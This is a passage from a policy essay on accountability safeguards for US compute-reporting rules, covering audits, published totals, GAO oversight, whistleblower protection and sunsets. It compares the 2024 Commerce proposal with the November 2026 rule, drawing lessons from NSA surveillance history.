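The calculation fails if the department picks the sample. Suppose officials have wrongly shared 300 of 10,000 reports and show the auditor only some of the other 9,700. The auditor then has no chance of finding a violation, however many reports they read. Even an honest department can cause this problem if its log is incomplete, because a random sample will miss any report the log omits. The same flaw affected the NSA's reviews of improper searches. The auditor could guard against it by comparing the log with the providers' lists of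 what they filed and the other agencies' lists of what they hold. A report that another agency holds but that is missing from the log is itself a violation worth investigating.

Companies will object that every extra reader could leak their trade secrets. Auditors can reduce that risk by reading the reports on the department's premises and taking away only their notes. They should keep those notes on their own computers, because CIA employees searched Senate investigators' files when the investigators worked on the agency's network. A handful of auditors also adds much less risk than a dozen agencies with their own copies.

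An auditor would learn less from sampling if the department used an AI model to rank customers by suspicion. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks describes how secrecy hides an agency's work from the public, while the agency itself may rely on algorithms that its own staff cannot fully explain. An auditor could read every report in a sample and still not know why the model had flagged one carmaker and passed over another. The auditor would have to test the model directly, for instance by feeding it pairs of invented reports that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's bank, and comparing the scores.

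### Yearly totals and the question of worth

Yearly totals would show outsiders whether the system was growing. The most useful totals would count the reports, the times each agency received or searched them, and the notices that judges allowed officials to delay. Providers could publish their own counts as a check on the department's. Companies that receive surveillance orders already publish counts of them in broad ranges. Deeks argued in an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), that technology companies can check secret government work because they have knowledge that Congress and the courts lack.

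Very small totals can reveal a company's identity. If only three foreign companies crossed the threshold in a year, a table showing one report from South Korea would practically identify the company. The department could publish ranges, or leave out the breakdown by country and industry until the totals were larger.

The totals should also include results, because a programme can satisfy the lawyers and still do more harm than good. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, described this risk in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015). She thought the NSA's many lawyers and compliance staff took the rules seriously, although violations were frequent. But she argued that they concentrated on whether the agency could legally do something, at the expense of whether it should. Legal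 review can miss some harms because courts enforce only some of people's privacy interests.

The phone-records programme fits her account quite well. Lawyers and judges spent years working out who could search the records and how, but the public had no independent assessment of what the programme had achieved until the Privacy Board's report in 2014.

Several of the safeguards for compute reporting have the weakness Schlanger describes. An auditor with a list of permitted purposes will check whether each disclosure had one of those purposes, but may never ask whether the department needed the reports. Congress could require a public answer to that question every year. The department would have to record from the first year what each report led to, because nobody can reconstruct the results afterwards. The agencies that use bank reports mostly haven't kept such records. If hardly any reports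 had led to action after three years, either the threshold would be wrong or the rule would be unnecessary.

The same review should count what the rule costs small providers. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their scheme covers only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose jobs cost at least tens of millions of dollars. That reasoning works for training reports, but not for the 2024 proposal's much broader identity checks. The proposal let a company that only resold another provider's services adopt that provider's identification programme, but exempting providers below a minimum size from the whole duty would help small firms more. The safeguards need not burden them much, since the department could pay for the audits, the totals and the cleared lawyers.

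### Secure overseers and protected insiders

The GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss, is probably the best place for the auditor. Its poor access to intelligence records would matter less for compute reports, which would go to the Commerce Department first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the November 2026 rule, expressly preserves the GAO's access to information collected under the act. The GAO would still have trouble inspecting copies held by an intelligence agency. Congress could prevent this by forbidding the department to share a report with any agency that would not let the GAO inspect its copy.

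The 2018 Act also lets the chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant committee obtain export reports and licence applications, so the minority can at least find out what officials are doing. This is an improvement on the intelligence committees, where the majority stopped Wyden in May 2026 from even describing the activities that worried him. But the Act still bars members from publishing a company's confidential information unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

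Auditors and legislators often need an employee to tell them where to look. Federal law protects most civil servants who report lawbreaking, but generally not if they publicly disclose something a statute makes secret. Officials who leak a company's trade secrets also commit a crime. A Commerce Department employee who saw someone misusing reports would therefore have to go to an inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints. After inspectors general were removed in January 2025, employees have reason to doubt that one can protect them. A direct channel to the GAO would be more secure.

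Employees of cloud providers have less protection. A 2016 law shields people from trade-secret lawsuits for confidentially reporting a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, but it doesn't stop their employer from firing them. The 2024 proposal gave a Commerce Department address for reporting violations but promised no protection to people who used it, and the address was unsuitable for employees who suspected the department itself.

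### A sunset that stops the collection

Section 702 surveillance continued after the law lapsed in June 2026 because existing orders outlasted it. A compute statute could avoid this by ending both providers' duty to report and officials' authority to search old reports on the day it expires. An abrupt stop would do less damage here than in surveillance, because providers keep their billing records, while an agency can't recover phone calls it didn't intercept. If Congress restored the law three months later, it could require providers to file the missing reports.

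Congress did let one surveillance power end on its expiry date. Patel and Koreh report that the legal authority for the narrower phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection in 2015 expired in March 2020. They call the programme "chronically troubled", and the NSA had already shut it down after repeated mistakes. The expiry is therefore weak evidence that Congress would end a reporting system that officials still wanted, but it did keep the NSA from restarting the programme later under its old authority.

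Congress should also decide on renewal. The national emergency behind the 2024 proposal expires every year unless the president renews it, and presidents of both parties have kept renewing it. Under the same proposal, restrictions on particular foreign customers would end after 365 days unless the Secretary of Commerce extended them by publishing a notice. Neither limit would have required supporters of the system to win a vote in Congress.

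These legal safeguards may not restrain a government determined to use the data. STELLARWIND began outside the statute. Legislatures can also remove protections when they are most needed. Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records during the Second World War, and William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had then given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

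Legal limits still have some effect because officials may refuse to break them. The dispute among officials in 2004 interrupted the NSA's collection of internet metadata, but only until a judge accepted a new legal theory. Deletion protects better against a determined government. If the department had to destroy each report after two years unless it was part of an open investigation, a later administration would inherit far fewer reports.

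### How the two rules measure up

Neither the January 2024 proposal nor the November 2026 rule has most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds and interpretations | Yes for the technical conditions, but without comments first | Threshold published, with comments only after it took effect |
| Closed list of purposes | No | None announced |
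| Right to challenge a demand | Providers could petition the Secretary against a penalty | Very limited, apart from constitutional claims |
| Opponent in closed proceedings | No | None announced |
| Notice to customers | Mentioned only in a definition | None announced |
| Independent auditor | Audits of providers, not of the department | GAO access under the 2018 Act |
| Yearly totals | No commitment | None announced |
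| Overseer the president cannot remove | None of its own | GAO only |
| Sunset | Only for restrictions on foreign customers, and the Secretary could extend them | None announced |
| Protected channel for employees | An address, but no protection | None announced |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal applied its best safeguards to restrictions on foreign customers' access. The Secretary would have had to issue an unclassified explanation before restricting a customer's access, and then notify two congressional committees within ten days. The proposal included nothing similar for training reports. The surveillance record suggests that those reports need explanations, time limits and notices to Congress even more than restrictions do, because they are hidden.

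The proposal required providers to certify that each report was "true, correct, and complete" and to file a correction within 15 days of learning of a mistake. But it did not require the department to send the correction to other agencies that had received the original.

The November 2026 rule needs fewer safeguards because it collects less. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes its main reporting duty as monthly reports, which are a condition of an exemption for American companies in five countries. Licence applications will contain more detail, and export law does not prevent other agencies from seeing it. The bureau decides applications case by case, so what the rule means in practice could be settled through decisions that only the applicants see.

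Publication has already been useful, because within days it let Morrison Foerster dispute the bureau's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements. A confidential letter to a few operators would have been much harder to dispute.

It is less clear who is accountable for a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies will send their comments to a bureau that did not draft the text. Outsiders will also struggle to learn what the drafters intended, because courts have held that freedom of information law does not apply to the National Security Council.

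The Secretary of Commerce can also extend the reporting duty without a new rule. After consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, the Secretary may add countries to the five, and the reporting condition would then apply to chips for American companies in the added countries.
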